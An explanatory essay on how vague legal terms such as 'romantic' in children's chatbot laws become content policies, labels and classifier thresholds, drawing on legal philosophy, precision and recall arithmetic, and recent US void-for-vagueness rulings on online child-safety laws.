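# Turning vague legal categories into content policies that classifiers can enforce

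## From a legal word to an automated decision

Content moderation means deciding which messages, images and videos an online service will carry, and for whom. Much of it begins with an ordinary word in a law or a company rule, such as "intimate" or "romantic", and ends with a computer program that sorts millions of items by whether they fit that word. People define the word in detail, collect examples, choose how high the program's confidence score must be before it acts, and hear complaints afterwards.

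In an invented case, a fifteen-year-old waiting in a hospital for news of her mother tells a companion chatbot (a program for ongoing, friendly conversation) that she is scared. The chatbot replies, "I've been thinking about you all day. I wish I could hold your hand right now." The law in her state forbids companion chatbots from holding romantic conversations with minors.

Several people have to decide whether that reply is romantic, each with different information. The legislators chose the word, perhaps with a short definition, without seeing the reply. A policy writer at the chatbot company has to decide whether tender talk counts when nobody has mentioned dating or desire. A labeller, who sorts sample messages by hand, may see the two sentences without the hospital context and reasonably mark them romantic. The company's classifier, a model that takes content and returns a category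 or a score, gives the reply 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company blocks anything above 0.6, so the girl never receives the reply. If she complains, a reviewer who reads the whole conversation may well conclude that an aunt could have written the same thing, and lift the block.

### Who decides at each link

Legislatures choose the legal category. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) reported in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, and that the laws differed significantly in which products they cover and what they require. New York, one of the twelve, enacted another law in October. Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that it gives a dozen definitions of "unsafe AI companion features", prohibits those features when a chatbot interacts with a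 child under 18, and lets the state attorney general's office sue developers. Courts ultimately decide what such a category means, often long after companies have had to act on their own reading of it.

Company staff write the content policy, the document that says which content the company prohibits, which it allows and why. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small language model for labelling content, explains that the policies frontline reviewers use are meant to be "black and white codes" that leave little to personal judgement. These policies grow long as their writers try to cover more edge cases. Some of the rules in them are plainly choices. Vys' *[What It Takes] To Write LLM-Friendly Content Moderation Policy* describes how Vys, a group that works on child safety, wrote two policies on suicide and self-harm content, one for users aged 13 to 15 and one for users aged 13 to 17. The policy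 for the younger group removes posts that express active suicidal thoughts, while the other keeps them up behind a warning and out of feeds and search results. Vys acknowledges that the evidence was incomplete and says it accepted more over-removal for the younger group to be cautious.

Human labellers then apply the policy to examples. A label is a recorded judgement of whether an item falls in a category, and a golden label is one that the company treats as correct when it trains or tests a classifier. In *Case as Judge* (2026), twenty senior moderators labelled a starting set of cases over five rounds. Colleagues reviewed a random tenth of each round without seeing the earlier answers, and a batch passed only when agreement exceeded 95%. Agreement that high shows that the moderators read the policy alike, but they could all be reading it in a way the legislature would reject. When the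 policy changes, moderators search for the affected cases and label them again.

The classifier gives each new item a score. Engineers or product managers typically choose the threshold, which is the score above which the system acts. The company also chooses the action. Vys's policies have four outcomes, from removal to normal circulation, with two middle settings that keep a post available but stop the platform from recommending it. A chatbot company could withhold a reply, rewrite it or let it through.

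Appeals go to human reviewers, who can consider things the frontline code leaves out. But human review is slow, and according to *CoPE*, only a tiny fraction of moderation decisions can get it. The last step is the audit, in which someone checks a whole body of decisions. Levy reported that California enacted a law in September 2026 requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks their models pose to children and to submit to an independent audit of their compliance. Auditors also have to make choices, the most important of which is whose reading of the policy to use when judging whether a decision was correct.

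A bad result can come from any of these links, and it helps to know which. If the company's policy lists any wish for physical touch as romantic, then blocking the hospital reply is a policy error, because everyone correctly followed a flawed policy. If the policy exempts words of comfort and the labeller or the classifier missed the exemption, the block is an enforcement error.

### Open texture

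In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to doubt that even a careful policy writer could define "romantic" in a way that settles every case. He argued that a general word has clear cases but may leave unforeseen ones undecided, a feature he called open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) sets out the argument. Waismann imagined going next door to check that there was a cat in the room and finding one, which later grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. Neither the way people have used the word "cat" nor any further fact about the animal settles whether it is still a cat. The same could happen with "gold" if someone found a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation.

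Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, the blurred edge of a word like "pink". "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot," he wrote, because nobody knows in advance where the gap will appear. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises him for then treating open texture as the mere possibility of vagueness, and for confusing what a word means with what we can know. The basic observation survives that criticism. Shapiro and Roberts borrow an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The word "mother" caused no difficulty while the same woman normally produced the egg, carried the child and raised it. Once technology separated these roles, speakers had to make a new decision about the word. They could extend it, let it take on several senses, or coin terms such as "gestational mother".

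"Romantic" raises a similar problem. People learned to use the word for human beings, who have feelings or at least might have them. That assumption is in doubt when the sender is a program, and past usage does not settle whether a labeller should consider the wording, what the company designed the program to do, or the effect on the girl.

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes share only some of its features. Hart called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. Logic can't settle cases in the penumbra, because it only shows what follows once someone has decided what "vehicle" covers. "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and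 folded," Hart wrote, so "the classifier" has to make a decision that nothing dictates. He meant a person applying the law, but the point applies equally to a labeller.

Hart also described a tempting but mistaken way to settle unclear cases, in which a judge takes three features of an ordinary car (it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself) and makes them the test for every case. Under that test, an electric toy car is a vehicle and a bicycle is not, regardless of what the park rule was meant to achieve. A content policy that treats "says it has been thinking about the user" and "mentions touch" as the marks of romance makes the same mistake, and it flags the hospital reply as romantic.

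Hart took up the park again in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, where he traced the difficulty to two human limits. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not settled what they want in the cases they miss. The people who banned vehicles had decided that peace in the park was worth the loss of cars, but not whether to keep out a child with an electric toy car. Hart wrote that a lawmaker who tries to fix everything beforehand settles such questions, "but also in the dark".

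Teaching by example has the same limits as teaching by general words. If a father takes off his hat in church and tells his son to do the same, the boy may still wonder whether it matters which hand he uses or where he puts the hat. Moderators are guided in both ways, by the general words of a written policy and by the examples in a set of labelled items. On Hart's account, adding examples to a policy will reduce the number of open cases but not eliminate them.

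Lon Fuller (1958), replying to Hart in the same journal with *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, thought that Hart had put too much weight on single words. He imagined that some citizens want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet it is far from clear that the rule excludes this one. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, points out that the example therefore challenges Hart's core of clear cases, not just the penumbra of doubtful ones. Fuller largely accepted that some cases are doubtful, but he denied that language alone settles the clear ones. He thought rules look easy to apply when we can already see their purpose.

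Fuller's other example is a law that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. One man, waiting at three in the morning for a delayed train, sits upright and snores gently. Another has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the first man slept, but Fuller suggested that a judge who fined the second and released the first would be faithful to the law.

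The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses Garner v Burr, a 1951 English case about a man who fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and pulled it down the road behind a tractor. The law required pneumatic tyres on every "vehicle". The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court reversed their decision because the law aimed, among other things, to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels damage. Everyone involved knew what "vehicle" means in English, but they disagreed about what Parliament had done by using the word. Under a tax on vehicles, the same coop might not have counted as one.

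Fuller seems right that we rely on purpose even in easy cases. But purpose settles a case only if the possible purposes lead to the same answer. As Fuller observed, a noisy car must stay out of the park whether the aim is quiet or safety. The possible purposes lead to different answers about the hospital reply, which is harmless if the legislators wanted to keep sexual talk away from children, but close to what they feared if they wanted to stop children growing attached to a program that professes to care about them. Somebody has to find out or decide which aim counts, and if the policy writer doesn't, the labellers will have to.

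### Vague, ambiguous and evaluative words

A legal word can be vague as well as open-textured, and the two problems have different remedies. A vague word has no sharp boundary. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald, but repeating that reasoning leads to the absurd conclusion that no tyre ever goes bald. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by setting a minimum tread depth, which is somewhat arbitrary but which anyone can check.

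An ambiguous word has two or more separate meanings, as "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. "Romantic" is also ambiguous, since a romantic view of the sea need not involve a love affair, but a policy can resolve this in one sentence by naming the intended sense. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the rival meanings are very close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" for "tall". Vagueness is harder for a policy writer to resolve because there is seldom a good reason to choose one of these close meanings over the next.

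Evaluative words need a value judgement before anyone can apply them. For example, no instrument measures whether driving is "careless", so a court must form a view of how much care drivers owe to other people. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that such words are not vague, because they are meant to call for that judgement. Lawyers call a fixed measure such as a tread depth a rule, and a general criterion such as careless driving a standard. Many evaluative words also describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts these "thick" terms, such as "cruel" and "courageous", with "thin" ones such as "bad" and "right". "Suggestive", which is common in content rules, looks fairly thick because it at least directs the labeller's attention to sexual overtones. "Inappropriate" is much thinner, and a labeller given only that word must rely mostly on their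 own views.

### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

In 1907, the mathematician Émile Borel thought that questions about whether a vague word applies are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". He proposed replacing the sudden step from "no" to "yes" with a smooth curve of probabilities, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. A classifier's score is much like a point on that curve. The moderation system still has to produce a yes or a no, so it applies a threshold to the score.

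There are two common ways to get the score. Engineers can train a model on labelled items until it learns to give high scores to items that resemble the violations. Or they can hand the written policy to a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text that can follow instructions, and ask it to judge the item. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, gave advice on writing policies for language models to apply, though they thought the general-purpose models of the time hard to justify in working moderation systems, because they cost too much and ran too slowly. They also warned that undefined terms often cause misreadings: given a hate speech policy that does not name the groups it protects, a model may leave out gender or take in hobbyists. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*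 (2025) puts the task as estimating

$$p = P(\text{violation} \mid \text{instruction, policy, content})$$

and acting on the item when $p$ passes a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The policy is part of what the estimate depends on, so the same reply can get a different score after an edit to the policy, with no change to the model.

Moving the threshold changes decisions without changing any score. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails that a spam filter scores 0.99 and 0.51. At a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder; at 0.95, only the first does. The hospital reply, which scored 0.62, is removed at a threshold of 0.6 but allowed at 0.7.

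Every decision has one of four outcomes. Suppose a chatbot sends 100,000 replies to minors, of which 1,000 really do violate the policy on romantic talk, and the filter produces these (invented) counts:

| | Reply violates the policy | Reply complies with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags it | 900 (true positives) | 1,980 (false positives) |
| Filter lets it through | 100 (false negatives) | 97,020 (true negatives) |

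Recall is the share of violating items that the filter flags, which is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the policy, which is 900 out of 2,880, or about 31%. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, and lowering it does the reverse, so whoever sets it weighs missed violations against wrongly blocked replies. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide here because this filter scores 97.9%, while a filter that never flagged anything would score 99%. Google gives a similar warning about any category that appears only 1% of the time.

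Sorting replies into the table's columns requires someone to know which ones violate the policy. That is a reasonable assumption for clear cases. The hospital reply is a boundary case, meaning that competent readers of the same definition can disagree about it. Its golden label determines its column, so it can count as a success or a mistake depending on who labelled it.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that violate the policy in the first place. If $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of complying items that the filter wrongly flags, then

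$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

In the example, $b$ is 1%, $r$ is 90% and $f$ is 2%. If violations become ten times rarer while the filter and threshold stay the same, precision falls from about 31% to about 4%, so about 96 of every 100 blocked replies would not be violations. Test sets can hide this drop. Vys had people label more than 1,100 items to check its self-harm policies, and it included extra examples of the worst content because a random sample would have contained too few to test against. That is sensible for measuring recall, but precision on such a set will normally be higher than in everyday use.

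## When a law is too vague to enforce

A company that cannot work out what a legislature meant by "romantic" can guess, or it can ask a court to strike the law down. The US Constitution forbids the government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Judges have long held that punishing people under a hopelessly unclear law violates this rule, and they call such a law void for vagueness. Since almost every law has some unclear cases, judges have had to explain how much vagueness makes a law void, and their explanations are useful to people who write content policies.

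### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

*Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926) concerned an Oklahoma law that required builders working for the state to pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality" of the job or face fines or jail. The Supreme Court thought employers had no way of knowing what to pay. Wages in any area covered a range, and the law did not specify whether the current rate was the bottom, middle or top of it. It was also unclear whether the locality of a bridge was the nearest town or a much larger area. Justice George Sutherland wrote that a law violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning and differ as to its application". The required wage was a sum of money, but a rule based on a number is still vague if nobody can tell how to work out the number.

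In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and behave in a way "annoying to persons passing by". The Court found the ordinance too vague because, although people know what "annoying" means, different things annoy different people. A group could not know whether it was breaking the law until somebody walked past. Many content rules have the same weakness. For example, a ban on messages that "make users uncomfortable" allows or forbids the same message depending on who reads it.

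The usual statement of the doctrine comes from *Grayned v. Rockford* (1972). In 1969 about two hundred people demonstrated beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois. Police arrested forty of them, including Richard Grayned, who challenged his conviction under an ordinance against wilfully making noise that "tends to disturb the peace or good order" of a class in session. Justice Thurgood Marshall explained that a vague law may trap innocent people who had no fair warning, and that it also leaves police, judges and juries free to enforce it arbitrarily. Courts still use these two tests. Marshall nevertheless upheld the noise ordinance, writing that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language". "Disturb" is hardly more precise than "annoy", but people could judge noise near a school by whether it disrupted ordinary lessons.

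In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law because it allowed arbitrary enforcement. The law required people who loitered or wandered the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification when a police officer asked. The police had stopped or arrested Edward Lawson about fifteen times in under two years. The law didn't define what made identification credible, so each officer could decide whether to let a person go. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that giving the police minimal guidelines is a more important part of the vagueness doctrine than giving the public notice. A content policy that tells labellers to remove whatever is "inappropriate" gives them much the same discretion as those officers had.

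Judges couldn't agree on the clause at issue in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law set a minimum sentence of fifteen years for possessing a gun after three convictions for violent felonies, and it counted as violent any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Under the Court's earlier decisions, judges ignored what the defendant had done and imagined an ordinary instance of the crime. Justice Antonin Scalia found that this left them unsure how to estimate the imagined crime's risk and how much risk was enough. Anyone who builds a filter must similarly decide how to score an item and where to set the threshold. Scalia did not object to laws that require judging whether a person's actual conduct created a substantial risk.

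The clause was too vague even though some crimes plainly fell within it. Scalia recalled that the Court had once struck down a law against charging "unjust or unreasonable" prices for groceries, even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would obviously have broken it. A law can therefore have what Hart called a core of clear cases and still be void for vagueness.

How strictly judges apply these tests depends on the law. *NetChoice v. Griffin* (W.D. Ark. 2025) sets out the scale that the Supreme Court adopted in 1982. Courts tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation and in laws that carry only civil penalties. They are stricter about criminal laws, and strictest about laws that threaten free speech, because an unclear ban leads careful speakers to avoid lawful speech too. In *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964), a case about loyalty oaths for public employees, the Supreme Court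 warned that such people "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they would if the boundary were clear. The Court relied partly on the same concern when it struck down a federal ban on "indecent" online material in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). A platform can respond to an unclear law in the same way by lowering the threshold at which its filter blocks a post.

### Doubtful facts and undefined targets

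Some complaints about vagueness are really about how hard something is to prove. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court considered a federal law against offering or requesting material in a way that reflects the belief, or is meant to make someone else believe, that it is child pornography. A court of appeals had struck the law down as vague, partly because it worried that an email offering good pictures of children in bed might come from a grandparent with snapshots of toddlers in pyjamas.

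Scalia, writing for the Court, thought the court of appeals had confused the difficulty of proving a fact with uncertainty about which fact must be proved. A law is vague, he wrote, because of "the indeterminacy of precisely what that fact is". It may be hard to discover what the sender of that email believed or intended, but that is clearly what the jury has to discover, and juries decide such questions every day. If the evidence leaves jurors unsure, the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt protects the defendant. Scalia contrasted this law with earlier ones that had made guilt depend on whether conduct was "annoying" or "indecent", which he called "wholly subjective judgments without statutory definitions, narrowing context, or settled legal meanings".

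A classifier can have either problem, and its scores will look the same in both cases. Take the chatbot's reply to the girl in the hospital, which the classifier scored 0.62. Suppose the company's policy counts a reply as romantic only if the chatbot is playing the user's boyfriend or girlfriend. The reply alone doesn't show whether an earlier message set up that role. If an earlier message did so for 62% of similar replies, 0.62 is a sensible score. The policy makes clear which fact matters, and the score reflects uncertainty about that fact. Engineers could remove much of that uncertainty by giving the classifier the whole conversation.

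Now suppose that the policy contains nothing but the word "romantic". Of the labellers who sorted the training examples, 60% thought that any expression of longing was romantic, and all of them would mark this reply as a violation. The other 40% looked for signs of courtship or desire, and only one in twenty of them would mark it. A classifier that learned to predict their labels would give the reply a score of

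$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.62$$

This time the score mostly measures how many labellers held each view. The rest of the conversation won't settle which view is right, and hiring more labellers would only measure the split more accurately, so somebody has to choose a meaning.

A threshold works rather like a burden of proof. It is a reasonable way to deal with doubt about a fact, but it does little to settle what an undefined word means. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would let the hospital reply through without anyone having decided that comforting words are acceptable. If 70% of the labellers had read "romantic" broadly, the score would have been 0.715, and the filter would still have blocked the reply.

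### Recent rulings on online laws

Judges drew on much the same distinction in a case about children's data. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, passed in 2022, bars online businesses from using a child's personal information in ways they know, or have reason to know, are "materially detrimental to the physical health, mental health, or well-being of a child". It allows certain other uses only if the business can show a compelling reason that they are in the "best interests of children". NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, challenged the Act. In March 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel kept these restrictions blocked because they were probably too vague (Smith, 2026, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*).

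California had offered examples of material harm, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. Smith answered that these were extreme cases and that the Act gave businesses no guidance on difficult ones, such as lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. The words "a child" added to the problem, because a business with millions of young users could be liable whenever one of them suffered a harm that a regulator considered material.

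The state also argued that family courts apply a "best interests" standard all the time. Smith agreed that the phrase is clear enough there, but a family judge considers one child, with a full record of that child's circumstances. A business would have to predict what is good for every child who might use its service. This seems to be the most useful part of the opinion for anyone building a filter, because it shows that the same phrase can be workable for a decision-maker with plenty of information and unworkable for one with very little. A classifier that reads a single message has much less information than a family judge.

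The phrase "reason to know" did not fix the vagueness either. Requiring knowledge can make a law fairer, but here what businesses had to know was itself unclear. Smith also found the ban on "dark patterns", meaning interface designs that impair users' choices, too vague, because the Act defined dark patterns but not the material harm they had to cause. But the panel lifted the injunctions against the Act's definition of which services it covers and against its age-estimation rule, because NetChoice had not produced the evidence needed to challenge them in all their applications.

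Arkansas has lost several of these cases. In 2025, a judge struck down its age-verification law, partly because the law did not make clear which services it covered. According to Bloomberg Government's *Arkansas Social Media Verification Law Struck Down by Judge*, the state's lawyer argued that Snapchat was exempt, while one of the law's co-sponsors and the state's own expert witness thought it was covered.

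Arkansas then passed Act 901, which prohibits platforms from using any design, algorithm or feature that they know, or "should have known through the exercise of reasonable care", leads a user to buy a controlled substance, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. In December 2025, Judge Timothy Brooks of the Western District of Arkansas held that this was probably void for vagueness. He was troubled more by the lack of a standard of conduct that platforms could follow than by the list of results. Whether a platform had broken the law would depend on the sensitivities of some unknown user, and on what a jury later thought the platform should have known about that user. He compared such users to the passers-by in *Coates*.

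By contrast, Brooks thought another part of the Act was probably not vague. It penalises platforms that knowingly and wilfully expose minors to "online content promoting, or otherwise advancing, self-harm or suicide" when a suicide or serious attempt follows. He reasoned that this provision concerned a particular kind of content and required a guilty state of mind. "Promoting" surely has boundary cases, such as a song about despair, but a platform can at least examine the song without predicting what each listener will do. Brooks still barred state officials from enforcing either provision while the case continues, because he found that the Act probably violates the First Amendment. He could not stop parents from suing under it, because the officials in the case had no role in those suits.

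A second Arkansas law, Act 900, prohibits practices that "evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors. Axios's *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026) reports that a court blocked the law in April and found that NetChoice would probably succeed in showing that this provision is vague. Like Act 901, the provision makes a platform's guilt depend on how users react. The Arkansas Attorney General defended both Acts before the Eighth Circuit in the *Defendants-Appellants' Opening Brief* (2026), filed in August, and MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026) reports that NetChoice was still arguing against them in October. The outcome is uncertain, partly because the Eighth Circuit recently reversed Brooks in *Fayetteville Public Library v. Murray* (2026), where he had found an Arkansas law against giving minors "harmful" items vague and overbroad. That law, unlike Act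 901, contains a detailed definition based on the Supreme Court's obscenity test from *Miller v. California*.

#### The Texas duty to monitor and filter

Texas's House Bill 18 requires platforms to develop and carry out a strategy for keeping known minors away from certain content. This covers sexual material that Texas law defines as harmful to minors, and content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" other harms, including suicide, eating disorders, substance abuse, bullying and grooming. District judge Robert Pitman blocked this requirement in August 2024 and again, in a second lawsuit, in February 2025. Both times he held, among other things, that it was vague on its face. In the second ruling he asked when drinking alcohol becomes "substance abuse" and when an extreme diet becomes an "eating disorder". He thought an attorney general could exploit such gaps to enforce the law selectively.

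A policy writer would have to answer these questions before anyone could label a post. Pitman's ruling is also hard to reconcile with the later Arkansas one, in which the court found "promoting" suicide clear enough. The rulings may differ because the Arkansas provision punished only knowing and wilful violations.

In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, decided on 24 July, the Fifth Circuit kept the Texas duty blocked on another ground (Douglas, 2026). Section 230, a federal law from 1996, bars states from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Douglas held that this law overrides the Texas duty because filtering necessarily requires a company to monitor or remove other people's posts. That was enough to decide the case, so the court did not reach the constitutional questions and neither approved nor rejected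 Pitman's view of the listed harms. A chatbot company may not be able to use this defence, since its own program writes the replies. It would then depend more on constitutional objections such as vagueness.

Douglas also had to decide who may bring such a challenge. The second lawsuit came from a student group, a sixteen-year-old, an advertising agency and a man who posts about living with bipolar disorder. They feared that platforms would hide helpful posts about subjects such as suicide and addiction. Their best evidence was a YouTube executive's statement that the company might need "an overinclusive approach to content moderation" and could avoid large penalties only by withholding from known minors everything that mentions self-harm. Douglas replied that what YouTube "may" do is weak evidence of what it is likely to do. She held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to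 bring a claim, because the duty fell on the platforms and the plaintiffs had not shown that any platform would probably restrict their posts because of the law.

The doctrine has a serious practical weakness. Courts scrutinise vague speech laws strictly because they expect people to over-comply, yet the users whose posts would be removed could not sue until they had better evidence of that over-compliance. Douglas left open the possibility that they could supply it.

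After the ruling, the duty to monitor and filter remained blocked, as did a related duty to keep recommendation algorithms from undermining it. The court lifted the injunctions against three other requirements, which cover targeted advertising to minors, advertising of products unlawful for them, and age checks on sites where more than a third of the material is obscene or is sexual material harmful to minors. Pitman had never blocked the rule that users must register their age. Judge James Ho, who dissented in part, would have let the whole law take effect and asked the Texas Supreme Court what its terms mean, which would at least have given platforms an authoritative reading to work from.

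#### Cases that states have won

Ohio requires parental consent before children under 16 can open accounts on platforms "reasonably anticipated to be accessed by children". In June, a divided Sixth Circuit panel rejected NetChoice's challenge to the law in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, with Clay (2026) writing the main opinion. According to internetcases' summary of the decision, the law is not vague as applied to the social media operators it covers. Judge Alice Batchelder, who agreed with the result, wrote that "a statute is not vague just because it has a wide berth", according to WYSU's *Panel of federal judges upholds Ohio's age verification law on social media* (2026).

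Batchelder is right that breadth and vagueness are different. A ban on sending any message to a minor would be extremely broad but clear. Still, the ruling offers little help to a small service that does not know whether children are likely to visit it. Calvert (2026) argued in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* that the decision should not stand. Ohio still could not enforce the law in August, as MediaPost reported in *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now* (2026).

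Georgia's victory in October left open whether a duty to use "commercially reasonable" methods of age verification is too vague. A trial judge had held that it was, but the Eleventh Circuit rejected that ruling because NetChoice had never made the argument and the judge had raised it unprompted, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). Similar disputes now involve AI products, including a suit over Minnesota's law on nudification tools and objections to Washington's chatbot law.

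### Vague terms in private policies

The doctrine restrains governments, not companies. If a chatbot company blocks the hospital reply under its own policy against "inappropriate closeness", the girl cannot ask a court to strike down that policy for vagueness. Platforms also have constitutional rights of their own. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that choosing which posts to display can be protected speech.

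Still, there is a good argument that the doctrine should guide policies that a law compels. When a state orders companies to keep romantic talk away from minors, each company's policy determines what the order means in practice, and its labellers take the place of the police officer in *Kolender*. A state may not tell its own officers to act on whatever they find objectionable, so it arguably should not be able to achieve the same result by making companies do it, especially when the affected users may be unable to challenge the law themselves.

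Companies can reply that they have good reasons to prefer flexible terms. People can evade a published list of forbidden phrases by choosing different ones. Policy writers, like Hart's lawmakers, cannot foresee every case, so a precise rule may block something harmless they had not considered. Courts also accept more vagueness when the penalty is milder, and losing a message is far less serious than going to prison. A less admirable reason is that a company facing a vague law may fear that any exemption it writes down will be used as evidence of what it chose to allow.

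These are reasonable objections to publishing every detail, but they don't justify leaving labellers without guidance. A company can keep the word "romantic" in its public rules while giving its labellers a definition and examples of the comforting messages it permits. It can also leave room for judgement, as long as labellers know what they are supposed to judge. Whether a chatbot is presenting itself as the user's partner is sometimes hard to decide, but the question is definite, like the one about belief in *Williams*. The drawback of keeping such guidance secret is that users learn where the line is only when the filter blocks them.

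European law addresses that problem by regulating the companies' terms directly. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires services to explain their restrictions on users' content in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language". They must describe the automated tools and human review they use in moderation, and a service aimed mainly at minors must explain its restrictions in a way minors can understand. Services must also apply their restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for users' fundamental rights. These duties apply even to restrictions the company invented itself.

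The demand for clear terms reflects the European principle of legal certainty, under which people should be able to foresee how a rule will apply to them. In *Can Facebook's Community Standards Keep Up with Legal Certainty?*, Fasel and Weerts (2024) concluded that Facebook's rules fell short of this principle. If "unambiguous" meant that every future case must have an obvious answer, no company could comply, because general words can't settle every case in advance. A more realistic reading would have companies publish the boundary rulings they already give their reviewers, meaning the sentences and examples that each settle one kind of doubtful case.

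## Rules, standards and how much to decide in advance

A company that wants to give its labellers more guidance than the word "romantic" could explain the ban's purpose in a sentence or two and trust them to apply it sensibly, or it could list dozens of situations with an answer for each. Legislators face the same choice between a standard, such as a ban on careless driving, and a rule, such as a minimum tread depth for tyres. Lawyers have argued about this choice since the nineteenth century.

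Many laws mix rules and standards. In the hospital case, the law protects minors from romantic conversation. A birth certificate is enough to establish who is a minor, but "romantic conversation" remains a standard until somebody defines it.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while courts and officials give a standard its content afterwards. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour sets in advance how fast is too fast, but a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed leaves that decision to a court. Kaplow treated a law's complexity as a separate question, since a rule can be a single number or fill a book. In content policy, replacing a standard with a detailed rule moves most of the choices from the labeller to the policy writer.

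Rules and standards also call for different kinds of reasoning. *Bending the Rules*, a study of Facebook's hate speech policy by Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026), quotes Sullivan (1992) in *The Supreme Court, 1991 Term*: "Categorization is taxonomic. Balancing weighs competing rights or interests." Someone applying a rule asks which side of a line the facts fall on, while someone applying a standard considers everything relevant in light of the standard's purpose.

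In 2021, Facebook and its Oversight Board disagreed about how much a policy should decide in advance. During an argument about protests in Russia, one Facebook user called another a "cowardly bot", and the target reported the comment. Facebook removed it because its policy prohibited negative claims about a private person's character when that person complained. The Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review such decisions, agreed that the moderators had applied the policy correctly. It still reversed the removal, because nobody had weighed the mild insult against the value of political debate. Facebook replied that it had already weighed these interests when it drafted the policy.

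### Mistakes, evasion and discretion

Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, gathered the standard arguments for and against rules. Rules make it harder for officials to act on improper motives, from bribery to political bias, and they let people know in advance when the state will step in, so they can plan. But rules fit their purposes poorly. For example, a law might deny people under 21 the power to make contracts because immature people cannot choose freely. It will restrict some mature twenty-year-olds (over-inclusion) and fail to restrict some immature thirty-year-olds (under-inclusion). Kennedy noted that such a rule requires officials to reach arbitrary results. Lawmakers accept this when they think letting officials judge each person's maturity would be worse.

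A rule that blocks any mention of touch or of thinking about the user has both problems. It would block the hospital reply and allow a chatbot to tell a thirteen-year-old that she belongs to it and mustn't talk to other boys.

Rules are also easier to evade. Kennedy describes the "bad man" who learns exactly where the line is and stays just within it. A company that wants its chatbot to be as flirtatious as the law allows could train it to avoid each item on a published list. If the law used only the word "romantic", the company couldn't be sure what a court would accept and might be more cautious.

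Kennedy gives three replies to this argument. First, uncertainty discourages harmless behaviour as well as harmful behaviour, the same over-compliance that worries judges in vagueness cases. Second, a severe but uncertain penalty can deter less than a mild, almost certain one. Third, a clear rule lets potential victims see what it doesn't cover and take care, as when buyers inspect goods carefully because they know the seller need not mention defects. By the same reasoning, parents who know precisely what a filter blocks can watch for the rest.

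Adding more rules does not always make the law more certain. Kennedy's example is a legal system with different ages for voting, drinking, driving, contracting and marrying, where people may start to dispute which age applies. Long content policies have the same problem. If a message about a break-up mentions sex, a threat and self-harm, a labeller first has to work out which policy takes priority.

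### When a detailed rule pays for itself

Kaplow's main contribution was to ask what each form costs and who pays. Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to research and settle the content in advance. Standards cost more to apply, because somebody has to settle the content each time. In simple form, a rule is worth writing when

$$D < N \times s$$

where $D$ is the extra cost of drafting it, $N$ is the number of cases that will arise, and $s$ is the saving on each case.

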